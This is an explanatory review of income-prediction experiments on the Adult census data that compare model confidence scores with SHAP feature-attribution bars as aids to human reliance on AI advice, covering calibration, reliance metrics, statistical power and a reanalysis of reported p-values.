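# Feature attributions versus confidence scores in income-prediction experiments

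## What do people predict in these experiments, and what does the AI show them?

Researchers use income-prediction experiments to study how people use advice from an AI model. Each participant reads a short profile of a person from old US census data and guesses whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The participant then sees information about a model's prediction for the same person and gives a final answer. Some participants see a confidence score, which is the probability the model assigns to its predicted answer. Others see feature attributions, which are numbers measuring how far each attribute of the profile pushed the prediction up or down. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) compared the two directly in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, and later researchers have reused their task.

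The model is good at the task but makes mistakes, so people who always follow it or always ignore it make avoidable errors. Researchers want to know which kind of information helps people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

### The Adult data set

The profiles come from the Adult data set, which Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker of Silicon Graphics donated to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive, in 1996. The repository's *Census Income* (1996) page lists 48,842 people and 14 attributes, including age, type of employer, education, marital status, occupation, race, sex, weekly working hours and native country. Becker kept only people over 16 who worked at least some hours and had more than a token income. According to the original notes, preserved in the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, 23.93% of the people had incomes above $50,000,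 or 24.78% after rows with missing values were removed.

That share affects how to interpret any accuracy figure, because a person who answered "below" for everybody in the data set would be right 76% of the time. The notes describe the task as a "hard domain", and the best learning algorithm they list is still wrong on about 14% of cases. Because a constant answer scores so well, experimenters seldom draw cases at random. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, picked 40 cases with equal numbers above and below the line, so that a constant answer would be right only 50% of the time.

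The archive's description mentions a "1994 Census database", but the Census Bureau produces many data products, and for years nobody had documented exactly which one the data came from. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the rows to the 1994 Annual Social and Economic Supplement of the Current Population Survey, a household survey that the Bureau runs to measure employment. They rebuilt the data set from the survey files and found exact matches for 13 of its 15 columns (the 14 attributes plus income) and a very close match for native country. The remaining column is a survey weight, which is used to make the sample representative of the population and doesn't describe the individual. Two other attributes both record education, one as a label and one as a number. An experiment that shows participants only five or eight attributes therefore omits less information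 than the count suggests.

Researchers choose this task for practical reasons. Ma and colleagues point out that it needs little expertise and carries limited risk, so ordinary volunteers can do it. Most people have some idea which jobs pay well and how pay changes with age. The survey also recorded each person's income, so researchers can mark every answer right or wrong immediately. Many real decisions can't be checked this way. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

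The task also has drawbacks, the most obvious being the age of the data. In 1994 the median US income was $26,000, so people earning more than $50,000 were fairly well paid. Participants who judge by today's pay will probably answer "above" too often unless the researchers first show them the income distribution from that year.

The $50,000 line is also arbitrary. Ding and colleagues found that it was at the 76th percentile of individual income in 1994, but at the 88th among Black Americans and the 89th among women, so the large majority of Black people and women in the data set fall below it. A standard logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns a weighted sum of attributes into a probability, is right for 85% of all cases, 91.4% of the Black people and 92.7% of the women. When Ding and colleagues moved the line through a range from $6,000 to $70,000, accuracy and the gaps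 between groups both changed substantially. The difficulty of the task, for both participants and the model, therefore depends on where the line is set.

The attributes include race and sex. Zhang and colleagues showed both to their participants, while Ma and colleagues showed neither. Using a stranger's sex to predict income is a good strategy in the experiment, but a lender who did the same could break US anti-discrimination law. Lessons about which attributes people should rely on therefore will not carry over unchanged to settings like lending.

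The participants' answers also have little real consequence. Zhang and colleagues paid a bonus of 5 cents for each correct final answer and deducted 2 cents for each wrong one, and they acknowledge that the task is contrived. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) argue that trust exists only where a person sees some risk in depending on the AI, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust. The cash bonus and the focus on what participants did, rather than what they reported feeling, partly address this objection. But a loss of 2 cents is a very small risk, so "reliance" is a safer word than "trust" for the behaviour in these experiments.

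Ding and colleagues offered a replacement called ACSIncome, with data on more than 1.6 million people from the Census Bureau's 2018 American Community Survey. It has ten attributes and, for continuity, the same $50,000 threshold. Three years later, the original Adult task was still among the most common in research on fair classification, according to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which used both datasets.

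These flaws weaken a comparison between two kinds of AI information less than they weaken a claim about income or fairness, because participants in every condition see the same kind of old profiles and the same odd income cutoff. The flaws still limit how well a result generalizes, since a finding about volunteers who guess strangers' incomes for small payments may not hold for a professional with years of training and something at stake.

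### One trial, step by step

Zhang and colleagues trained their model on 70% of the people in the data set and drew the trials from the other 30%, so the model gave advice only on people who were not in its training data.

The trial opens with a profile, a table of eight attributes. One example describes a married white man of 50 who works 40 hours a week in the private sector as an executive or manager, with a value of 10 for years of education. A "chance" column shows, for each attribute, how many out of ten people with the same value earned more than $50,000. It shows 5 for his occupation, 4 for his age and for his marital status, 3 for his sex and for his race, and 2 for each of the other three attributes. The column gives participants some of the background knowledge an expert would have, but each number covers only one attribute, so participants still have to combine them. The highest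 number in this profile is 5, but a man who is married, middle-aged and a manager may well have better odds than that.

The participant then makes a guess without help. A ten-second countdown delays the submit button to discourage careless clicking. Next, depending on the condition, the software shows the model's prediction alone, with a confidence score, or with attribution bars. If the guess and the prediction agree, the software records that answer as final. If they disagree, the participant chooses between them. In some conditions, the participant has to decide whether to use the model's prediction without seeing it. At the end, the participant learns whether their guess and the model's prediction were each correct.

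Asking participants for a guess before showing them the AI's answer has become standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on human reliance on AI and found that 20 did this. Four showed the AI's answer from the start, some of them alongside the two-step version. Without an independent first guess, a researcher cannot tell whether the AI changed a participant's mind or the participant would have given the same answer anyway.

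### The confidence score

With two possible answers, a confidence score runs from 50% to 100%. If a model gives a person a 30% chance of earning more than $50,000, it predicts "below" with a confidence score of 70%. Zhang and colleagues expressed the score as a frequency because people tend to understand frequencies better than probabilities. They told participants that the model's prediction was correct some number of times out of 10 "on individuals similar to this one". Rounding to tenths leaves only six possible messages, from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, so a score of 96% becomes "10 times out of 10", which implies certainty.

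A score helps only if it matches how often the model is right, a property called model calibration. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions and gives each of them a confidence score of 80%. If the model is well calibrated, about 80 of the 100 turn out to be right. If only 65 do, the model is overconfident. The same has to hold at every level of confidence, which in symbols reads:

P(prediction is correct, given confidence c) = c, for every value of c

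Ma and colleagues made sure that the model's scores were calibrated on their cases. In each batch of 20, ten cases had scores below 70%, averaging 60%, and the model was right on six of them. The other ten averaged 80%, and the model was right on eight. The model was a logistic regression, which tends to give calibrated scores because its training directly penalises assigning a low probability to what happened. Other models, such as support vector machines, need a correction after training that maps their raw scores onto observed frequencies. Zhang and colleagues checked their own models and found that the scores matched the outcomes very well.

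To be useful, a calibrated confidence score must also be higher for some people than for others. A model that predicted "below" with 76% confidence for everybody in the Adult data would be perfectly calibrated, because it would be right 76% of the time, but nobody could use its score to pick out doubtful cases.

### Feature attributions

A feature attribution divides a single prediction among the attributes of the profile. Many methods do this additively, so that the contributions and a fixed starting point, called the base value, add up to the model's output:

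f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here f(x) is the model's output for person x, φ₀ is the base value (the model's average output over the data), and φ₁ to φₙ are the contributions of the n attributes. A positive contribution moves the output towards "above $50,000" and a negative one towards "below".

For a yes-or-no prediction the output is usually in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability. Zero stands for 50%, positive numbers for more and negative numbers for less. The conversion back to a probability is:

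p = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x)))

In an invented example, a profile has a base value of −1.2, which corresponds to a probability of 23%. Marital status contributes +1.1, occupation +0.9, age +0.4, years of education −0.5 and working hours −0.1. Adding these to the base value gives 0.6, which converts to 65%, so the model predicts "above" with a confidence score of 65%.

The attributions and the confidence score thus come from the same output, but to get the score from the attributions, a reader must add them up, which people may not do, and then convert the sum to a probability. Bars of equal length can represent different changes in probability. An extra contribution of +1 would raise this person from 65% to 83%, but would raise someone already at 88% only to 95%.

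Zhang and colleagues drew each attribute's contribution as a horizontal bar. Orange bars pointed to an income above $50,000 and blue bars to one below it, and a light blue bar at the bottom showed the base value. Participants could work out the model's prediction by comparing the total length of the orange bars with that of the blue bars.

To compute the contributions they used Shapley values (SHAP), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee set out for machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The idea comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who wanted a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its players. In this setting the players are the attributes and the winnings are the gap between the base value and the model's output. The contribution of attribute i is:

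φᵢ = Σ [ s! × (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of attributes that leaves out attribute i. Here s is the number of attributes in S, n is the total number of attributes, and ! means factorial (4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). v(S) is the model's average output when the attributes in S take this person's values and the others vary as they do in the data. The right bracket is the change in average output when attribute i is added to S. The left bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the attributes in S come before attribute i when all the attributes are revealed one at a time in random order.

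An example with two attributes shows how the formula works. Suppose the model's output is −1.2 with no information about a person, 0.0 given only marital status, −0.4 given only occupation, and 1.2 given both. If marital status comes first, it adds 1.2 and occupation then adds another 1.2. If occupation comes first, it adds 0.8 and marital status then adds 1.6. Averaging over the two orders gives 1.4 for marital status and 1.0 for occupation. These sum to 2.4, the difference between −1.2 and 1.2. The averages always sum to the difference between the base value and the full output, because the steps in each order do. With eight attributes, there are 40,320 orders and 128 sets to weigh for each attribute, so software often uses shortcuts.

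A contribution describes how the model uses a feature. A long bar for marital status means that the model relies heavily on it, but does not show that marrying would raise anyone's pay.

### How researchers measure reliance

Trust calibration means that people follow the AI more when it is likely to be right and less when it is likely to be wrong. Appropriate reliance is a stricter standard that requires people to follow the AI whenever it is right and overrule it whenever it is wrong. Following a wrong prediction is overreliance, and overruling a correct one is underreliance. A person with well-calibrated trust can still overrely. For example, someone who sensibly follows ten predictions, each with a calibrated confidence of 90%, will on average follow one wrong prediction.

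People can also trust a good model for reasons unrelated to its quality. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if the model's quality causes it. They propose testing this by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. If trust does not change, something other than the model's quality caused it, perhaps a polished interface.

Zhang and colleagues measured behaviour in three ways. Switch percentage is how often a participant who disagrees with the AI adopts its answer; when that answer is hidden, it is how often the participant delegates to the AI. Agreement percentage is how often the final answer matches the AI's, whether or not they initially disagreed. AI-assisted accuracy is the share of final answers that are correct.

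These measures can have little in common, as ten invented trials show. Ana and Ben make the same first guesses and see the same AI predictions. They respond differently only in trials 7 to 10, when the AI disagrees with them.

| Trial | True income | First guess | AI's prediction | Ana's final answer | Ben's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below | below | below | below | below |
| 2 | below | below | below | below | below |
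| 3 | above | above | above | above | above |
| 4 | below | below | below | below | below |
| 5 | above | above | above | above | above |
| 6 | above | below | below | below | below |
| 7 | above | below | above | above | below |
| 8 | below | above | below | below | above |
| 9 | below | below | above | below | above |
| 10 | above | above | below | above | below |

The AI and the first guesses are each right in seven of the ten trials. Two more participants, Carla and Dev, make the same first guesses. Carla always takes the AI's answer, and Dev never changes his mind. The scores are as follows.

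| | Switch percentage | Agreement percentage | Accuracy | Overreliance (AI wrong in 3 trials) | Underreliance (AI right in 7 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 80% | 90% | 1 of 3 | 0 of 7 |
| Ben | 50% | 80% | 50% | 3 of 3 | 2 of 7 |
| Carla | 100% | 100% | 70% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 7 |
| Dev | 0% | 60% | 70% | 1 of 3 | 2 of 7 |

Ana and Ben have the same switch and agreement percentages, but Ana is right nine times and Ben five, because she switches when the AI is right and he switches when it is wrong. Carla and Dev are equally accurate, although one always switches to the AI's answer when they disagree and the other never does. Ana overrelies on the AI only in trial 6, where she and the AI made the same mistake, so there was no disagreement to alert her.

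Researchers also disagree about how to classify trial 6. Raees and Papangelis found three ways of defining appropriate reliance in the literature. Ten of their 22 studies take what they call the traditional view, under which only the AI's answer and the final answer count, so trial 6 is overreliance. Another ten follow a 2023 proposal by Max Schemmer and colleagues, which excludes such trials because the AI influenced nobody. The proposal uses two ratios. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch when they were wrong at first and the AI was right, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Ana scores 100% on both and Ben 0% on both, while Carla scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and Dev the reverse. The last two studies look at how far the technology dominates the person, for better or worse.

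Overreliance can therefore be calculated in different ways. Ben overrelies in all three trials in which the AI is wrong. But the formula in Raees and Papangelis' appendix counts only the correct first guesses that a person abandons for a wrong AI answer, and divides that number by all initial disagreements. This gives Ben an overreliance of two out of four, or 50%.

Accuracy remains the most common measure, reported in 16 of the 22 studies. Thirteen report overreliance and only eight report underreliance, an imbalance that Raees and Papangelis criticise. Switch and agreement percentages appear in eight studies each. The review classes all three measures that Zhang and colleagues used as measures of reliance that cannot alone show whether the reliance was appropriate. It excluded studies that reported only such measures. Zhang and colleagues calculated the switch percentage separately for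 each level of the model's confidence. A percentage that rises with confidence is evidence of trust calibration, though it doesn't show whether each switch was to a correct answer.

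## What happened when model confidence and feature attributions were compared directly?

Zhang and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, 72 people made income predictions with or without the model's confidence score. In the second, nine more people did the same task with attribution bars. People who saw the confidence score followed the model more selectively, adopting its answer more often when its confidence was high. The researchers detected no such change in the people who saw attribution bars, and neither display made final answers more accurate. The first experiment is reasonably solid, but nine people are too few to show that attributions have no effect.

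### A task where people and the model are close

The researchers wanted a task on which people and the model would do about equally well. If a model is far better than its user, the user can do well by following it every time, so knowing which predictions to doubt helps little.

They contrasted this with an experiment in which the model was far more accurate than people. In Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with 80 participants in each condition. People working alone were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as chance, and the model was right 87% of the time. Seeing the model's answer raised people's accuracy to 61.9%. Adding a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the most weight in the model's decision raised it to 72.5%. Telling people instead that the model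 was about 87% accurate worked about as well, at 74.6%.

On a task like that, almost anything that makes people follow the model more will make them more accurate, whether or not they have a good reason to follow it. Lai and Tan also tested a heatmap that shaded words at random. People who saw it followed the model in 73.4% of cases, fewer than the 78.7% with the real heatmap but significantly more than with no heatmap. A gain in accuracy on the hotel reviews is therefore weak evidence that people can tell good predictions from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues chose a narrower gap between human and model accuracy, so that people would have to tell good predictions from bad ones to benefit.

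### The design of the first experiment

Zhang and colleagues recruited their 72 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They varied three things, each with two versions:

- whether participants saw the model's confidence score;
- whether participants saw the model's prediction;
- whether the model used all eight attributes in the profile or lacked marital status.

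This "2×2×2" design has eight combinations, and nine people worked under each one.

Hiding the prediction changes the decision, because participants can no longer look at the model's answer and adopt it if it seems plausible. They have to decide whether to hand the case over knowing only their own guess and, in half of these groups, the model's confidence. Some participants also had information the model lacked, because marital status was removed from the model but kept in their profiles. Professionals often have this kind of advantage. A doctor, for example, can see things about a patient that are never entered in the database.

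The design also makes better use of a small sample. The researchers could estimate the effect of the confidence score by comparing all 36 people who saw it with all 36 who did not, because the other two factors were balanced across the two groups. They did not have this advantage in the second experiment.

Each profile listed age, type of employer, years of education, marital status, occupation, race, sex and weekly working hours. Every participant also saw the "chance" column, so even people who received no advice from the model had some statistical help. Their accuracy was therefore probably higher than it would have been with the profile alone.

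Participants completed 20 training trials and then 40 task trials. For the task trials, the researchers divided the range of confidence scores into five bands and took eight trials from each. If they had drawn the trials at random, most would have had high scores, because a calibrated model that is right about 85% of the time is confident in most cases, and the model would easily have beaten most volunteers. If the model is well calibrated and the scores average out at the middle of each band, the number of correct predictions should be roughly as follows.

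| Model's confidence | Trials | Correct predictions to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 8 | 4.4 |
| 60–70% | 8 | 5.2 |
| 70–80% | 8 | 6.0 |
| 80–90% | 8 | 6.8 |
| 90–100% | 8 | 7.6 |
| All | 40 | 30.0 |

Thirty out of 40 is 75%, the accuracy Zhang and colleagues report for their model. In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2025) borrowed this procedure for a later experiment because their model was right on 82% of unselected cases, which they considered very high for lay people.

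The sampling makes the confidence score more useful than it would be in practice. In the experiment, one trial in five had a score barely above 50%, so participants who noticed this had many chances to act on it. Someone using the same model on ordinary cases would see far fewer doubtful predictions.

Results from Lai and Tan suggest that presenting the confidence score as "N times out of 10" matters. In a side experiment, they falsely told some participants that the model was 50% accurate, and these people still followed it more than people who saw no accuracy figure. When the message added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", the share of cases in which people followed the model fell by about 10% and was no longer significantly different from the share among people who saw no figure. Their figure described the model's overall accuracy, whereas the score in the income task changed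 from person to person, but readers have to interpret both numbers.

The mean bonus was $1.16. If it covered only the 40 task trials, at 5 cents for a correct answer and minus 2 cents for a wrong one, the average participant was right about 70% of the time, since 28 correct answers would earn $1.40 and 12 wrong ones would lose 24 cents. Someone who followed the model on every trial would have been right 30 times and earned $1.30. That is only 14 cents more than the average participant earned, so the payments gave participants little reason to think hard about when to follow the model.

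### What the confidence score changed

People who saw the confidence score switched to the model's answer more often overall than people who did not, a statistically significant difference (F(1,64) = 4.64, p = .035). The F statistic compares the variation between conditions with the variation expected from individual differences alone. The p-value is the probability of an F at least that large if showing the score made no difference. The 64 is the number of participants minus the number of groups.

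More switching alone does not show that trust is calibrated, since random heatmaps in the hotel-review experiment also made people follow the model more. The interaction between showing the score and the model's confidence level tests this by measuring whether the effect of showing the score differs across the five confidence bands. This interaction (F(4,256) = 15.8, p < .001) was much stronger than the overall effect. Above 80% confidence, people who saw the score switched clearly more often than people who did not.

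People still delegated more cases to the model at high confidence when the researchers hid its prediction. The plausibility of the model's answer can't explain this, because participants hadn't seen the answer when they decided. But they had almost nothing except the confidence score to judge the model by, so it would have been surprising if they had ignored it.

Although people behaved more selectively when shown the confidence score, Zhang and colleagues found no significant gain in AI-assisted accuracy. People working alone were right on 65% of trials and the model on 75%. The researchers suggest that a person needs enough knowledge that the model lacks to correct its errors, and that their participants may not have had it.

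The null result on accuracy rules out a dramatic gain from the confidence score, but not a modest one. With 36 people on each side, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between people), so it could easily miss a smaller improvement.

### Nine people with attribution bars

For the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues recruited nine new participants and showed them the model's prediction with SHAP bars. They compared this group with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one that had seen only the model's prediction and one that had also seen a confidence score.

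The three groups differed in how often they switched to the model's answer (F(2,24) = 4.17, p = .028). They also differed in how switching changed across the five confidence bands (F(8,96) = 3.81). In follow-up (post-hoc) tests comparing pairs of groups, the group with confidence scores switched significantly more than each of the other two groups (p = .011 and p < .001). The group with attribution bars did not differ significantly from the group that saw only the prediction.

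Agreement percentage did not differ significantly between the groups. This can happen even when switch percentages differ, because agreement percentage also counts trials on which the person and the model agreed from the start. Suppose two people each agree with the model at first on 60% of trials. One switches on 30% of the remaining trials and the other on 50%. Their switch percentages differ by 20 points, but their agreement percentages are 72% and 80%, a difference of only 8 points. Chance differences in how often people agree with the model at first can easily hide a gap of that size.

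Still, accuracy depends on the final answers, and in the second experiment the groups differed on only one of the two reliance measures. Their AI-assisted accuracy did not differ significantly either. Zhang and colleagues concluded that attributions had not helped people calibrate their trust, and suggested that the bars do not clearly show how sure the model is.

### How much nine people can show

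The researchers recruited the nine people in the attribution group later than the other two groups, through a separate call. In the first experiment, the researchers could randomly assign each participant to any of eight groups, so the groups would differ only by chance and by what they saw. Participants on Mechanical Turk vary with the time of day, the day of the week and which other jobs are on offer. If the later group was more stubborn or less attentive, this would look like an effect of the attribution bars. There is no sign that this happened, but the design cannot rule it out.

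Of the 27 people in the second analysis, 18 had already contributed to the first. The first experiment had shown that people with a confidence score and people without one behave differently across the confidence bands, so the researchers could expect a three-way comparison that included these two groups to show a significant interaction whatever the third group did. The second experiment therefore does not replicate the finding about confidence scores, and only the nine new people provide new evidence.

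With only nine people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The true difference between the groups would have to be about 1.4 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With a difference that size, roughly nine out of ten people in the higher group would score above the lower group's average. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.8 standard deviations large. If attributions had a medium-sized effect of half a standard deviation, the experiment would have about a one in six chance of detecting it.

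Even if the attribution group and the prediction-only group had the same average switch percentage, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference would run from about one standard deviation below zero to one above it. The data would then be compatible with attributions making people switch much more or much less.

The published F statistics also allow a rough estimate of the confidence score's effect in each experiment. In the first, F(1,64) = 4.64 implies that people who saw the score averaged about 0.5 standard deviations higher than people who did not. In the second, if the attribution and prediction-only groups had about the same average, F(2,24) = 4.17 implies that the confidence group averaged about 1.2 standard deviations higher than both. Zhang and colleagues do not report these estimates. The estimates suggest that the groups reused in the second experiment showed an unusually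 large effect of confidence scores. The score may work better when people can see the full model's prediction, but averages from groups of nine can also vary widely by chance.

The null result for attributions came from nine people per group, too few to rule out an effect of one standard deviation, which would be about twice the average effect of the confidence score in the first experiment. The data are therefore consistent with attributions having no effect on switching, but also with attributions increasing it as much as confidence scores did.

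Each person also contributed fewer than 40 useful observations, because participants who can see the model's prediction can switch to it only on trials where they disagree with it. If people are right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 42.5% of trials, or 17 out of 40. That leaves an average of three or four disagreements per confidence band, and fewer if people and the model tend to make mistakes on the same cases. One changed answer can move a person's switch percentage in a band by 25 points or more.

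### A p-value that does not fit

One of the post-hoc results is hard to reconcile with the overall test. The argument below is an inference from the published numbers and does not appear in the paper.

The usual post-hoc method for comparing every pair of groups is Tukey's test. It divides the difference between two group averages by the standard error of a group average, which measures how much such an average would vary by chance. The result for the largest and smallest averages is the studentised range, q:

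q = (largest average − smallest average) / standard error

The overall F statistic uses the same standard error. Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be the distances of the three group averages from the overall average, measured in standard errors. With three groups of equal size:

F = (z₁² + z₂² + z₃²) / 2

Since F is 4.17, the three squares must add up to 8.34, which limits how far apart the highest and lowest groups can be. The gap is widest when the middle group is exactly halfway between the other two. The distances are then +2.04, 0 and −2.04, and q is 2 × √4.17, or about 4.08. The gap is narrowest when two groups have the same average. The distances are then about +2.36, −1.18 and −1.18, and q is √(3 × 4.17), or about 3.54.

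*Critical values for the Studentized range* lists critical q values of 3.53 for p = .05 and 4.55 for p = .01 for three groups with 24 degrees of freedom. The largest difference between any two groups in the second experiment must therefore have a p-value between about .02 and .05, so it cannot be .011 or below .001.

The two post-hoc results also constrain each other. For the confidence group to beat both other groups at the .05 level, both differences must reach 3.53 standard errors. The limit on the sum of squares allows this only if the attribution and prediction-only groups have almost the same average. If one difference grows, the other falls below the threshold. When the gap between the top and bottom groups is as wide as possible, the middle group is only 2.04 standard errors from the top group, which is not significant.

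The mismatch most likely arose because the post-hoc test used a different error term from the overall test. Each person contributed five switch percentages, one for each confidence band. Statistical software can treat the resulting 135 values as if they came from 135 separate people, which often makes the standard error and p-values too small. The published numbers are not enough to confirm this, and a different follow-up method or a reporting error could also explain the mismatch.

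The correction most weakens the claim that confidence scores made people switch more on average than attributions did. Support for that claim is borderline, with a p-value closer to .05 than to .001. The evidence that switching followed the model's confidence does not depend on the post-hoc tests, because it comes from the interactions, especially the one in the first experiment, which had 72 participants.

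### How later papers describe the result

Other researchers tend to leave out these limits when they cite the study. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites it as showing that explanations of individual predictions have no noticeable effect on trust calibration, but doesn't mention that the attribution group had nine people. Papantonis and Belle describe confidence information as more effective than explanations at improving both trust and joint accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy from either display.

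*Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) seems at first to contradict the study of confidence scores and attributions. It also used the Adult data, and three of its five researchers had worked on the earlier study. It lists support for trust calibration among the benefits of explanations. In its experiment, people trained a model by labelling cases that the software selected, and some of them saw feature attributions for the model's current prediction.

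The two studies use "trust calibration" to mean different things. In *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023), Ghai and colleagues' hypothesis concerned whether people would trust a model enough to deploy it, and whether this trust would differ between early and late in training. Both studies' results could be correct, because a person can learn from attributions that a half-trained model relies on the wrong attributes and still be unable to tell which of a finished model's predictions are wrong. Together, the results suggest that attributions may be more useful for judging a model as a whole than for judging a single prediction, although neither study tested this directly.

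### What the study did not test

The most important gap is that nobody in either experiment saw a confidence score and attribution bars together. A designer whose model produces both can show both, so the practical question is often whether to add attributions to a display that already has a confidence score. Attributions might help a person who sees a score of 90% notice that the prediction rests almost entirely on marital status, which may be a good reason to doubt it. They might also do harm if a detailed chart distracts people from the number or makes a doubtful prediction look well supported. Testing this would have required a fourth group that saw both, which would have let the researchers estimate the effect of each display with and without the other.

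Zhang and colleagues also did not test attribution bars under all the conditions of the first experiment. The nine participants saw bars for only one version of the model, so the researchers could not compare bars from the full model with bars from the model that lacked marital status. Attributions might have helped most in that comparison. If the bars for a married manager included none for marital status, a participant could see that the model had left out a relevant fact and adjust for it, whereas a confidence score does not reveal such an omission.

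The confidence scores matched the model's accuracy, so the experiments did not test what happens when the scores are misleading. They also did not test rules, examples or explanations in words, since the attributions were SHAP values drawn as bars.

Papantonis and Belle object more broadly to experiments that make explanations and uncertainty estimates compete. They argue that this treats an explanation as another signal of a prediction's reliability, when its main purpose is to help people understand the model. All three measures in the 2020 study concern people's final answers. If a participant learned from the bars how heavily the model weighs marital status but gave the same answers as before, the experiment would have recorded no effect.

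## Why might attribution bars fail to show how sure the model is?

When attribution bars add up to the model's output, readers can sum them to get its confidence score. If the bars for and against a high income nearly cancel, the model is close to 50% and could easily be wrong. The nine people who saw Shapley bars in Zhang and colleagues' second experiment could have used this to work out when to doubt the model, but the researchers found no sign that they did. The most likely reason is that people look at the bars one at a time and ask whether each reason makes sense, instead of adding them up. Most of the evidence for this explanation comes from small studies.

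### Two profiles with the same top bar

An invented example shows how much a reader can miss. The base value is −1.15 in log-odds, or a 24% chance of earning more than $50,000. The model's contributions for two people are as follows.

| | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | −1.15 | −1.15 |
| Marital status | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Education | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Occupation | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Age | +0.2 | −0.1 |
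| Working hours | 0 | −0.4 |
| Total | +1.85 | +0.15 |
| Chance of more than $50,000 | 86% | 54% |

The model predicts "above" for both people, and marital status has the longest bar in both charts. If the model is well calibrated, it will be wrong on about 14 of every 100 predictions like A's and 46 of every 100 like B's. Someone who checks only the top bar cannot see this difference in error rates.

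B's chart may even look more convincing than A's, although the model is less sure of B. Marital status makes up 72% of the total length of B's positive bars but only 43% of A's, so B's prediction seems to have one clear reason. The base value is also easy to overlook. A reader who adds up only the five attributes gets +1.3 for B, which corresponds to 79%.

When the base value is far below zero, attribution bars can be large even if the model is unsure. If no attribute contributes anything, the output is the base value, and the model predicts "below" with a confidence score of 76%. The attributes must together add 1.15 to bring the confidence down to 50%, so every doubtful prediction comes with sizeable positive bars. Zhang and colleagues had expected that no attribute might stand out in doubtful cases, and that such a chart would make people cautious. But in the two low-confidence charts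 they published, marital status was the main reason for predicting a high income.

### What an ideal decision-maker could learn from the bars

Bars could fail because they lack useful information or because people do not extract it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a way to separate the two. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each combination of attributes, prediction and explanation goes with each true answer. This person updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Let R be the average reward this person earns, X the attributes, Ŷ the model's prediction and Z the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that:

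R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The software computes the explanation from the person's attributes and the model's prediction, so the explanation adds no information about the person's income beyond what those contain. The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that a signal derived from another signal is never more useful than the original. By the same reasoning, the prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who sees every attribute the model uses. Anyone who offers people explanations is therefore assuming that they do not get everything they could from the attributes.

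The participants who saw Shapley bars also saw all eight attributes that the model used. An ideal decision-maker who saw those attributes would already know that 54% of people like B earned more than $50,000, so neither the bars nor the confidence score would help. The theorem alone therefore cannot explain why people responded to the score but apparently not to the bars.

Blackwell's result is more useful if the ideal decision-maker sees only the model's display and not the profile. This person can add up the bars and convert the totals to 86% and 54%, but cannot recover the bars from those percentages. The bars are therefore at least as useful to this person as the score in any decision. If real people do worse with the bars, the cause must be how they read them, because the bars contain all the information about the model's confidence.

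People need the total because it determines how much contrary evidence should lead them to overrule the model. Suppose a reader knows a fact about both people that the model does not, and that among people with the same profile this fact is twice as common below the income line as above it. The fact subtracts 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, from each total. B's chance of a high income falls from 54% to 37%, so the reader should overrule the model, but A's falls only from 86% to 76%, so the reader should not. A reader who cannot tell the two charts apart cannot decide whether the fact is strong enough to overrule the model.

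Explanations can also change people's answers for reasons that have little to do with their content. Guo and colleagues reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews and estimated that the real heatmaps improved accuracy by 10 percentage points and heatmaps that highlighted random words improved it by 7, with overlapping confidence intervals. Most of the gain apparently did not depend on which words the software highlighted.

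### Do people add up the bars?

Zhang and colleagues offered several speculative reasons for their null result. People without training in machine learning may not realise that they can infer the model's confidence by adding up the bars. They may instead check whether the top reasons are sensible, and marital status is a sensible reason whether the prediction is safe or doubtful. They may also have too much information to process, or ignore the chart. The visual design could be at fault, or the attribution method might not reflect certainty faithfully. The last possibility is unlikely for Shapley values, which add up to the model's output by definition.

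In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) provide some evidence on how people read the bars. They gave 102 students on an introductory machine learning course ten cases from the Adult data in which a model had predicted a high income, and asked whether each prediction was right. The students judged each case twice, first with the model's confidence score and then with Shapley bars added. Zhang and colleagues did not test the score and bars together.

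Students were right 59% of the time without the attribution bars and 61% with them, and the researchers concluded that the true difference was smaller than five percentage points. That conclusion is a little too firm, because the test assumed that 978 pairs of answers were independent, though they came from only 102 people.

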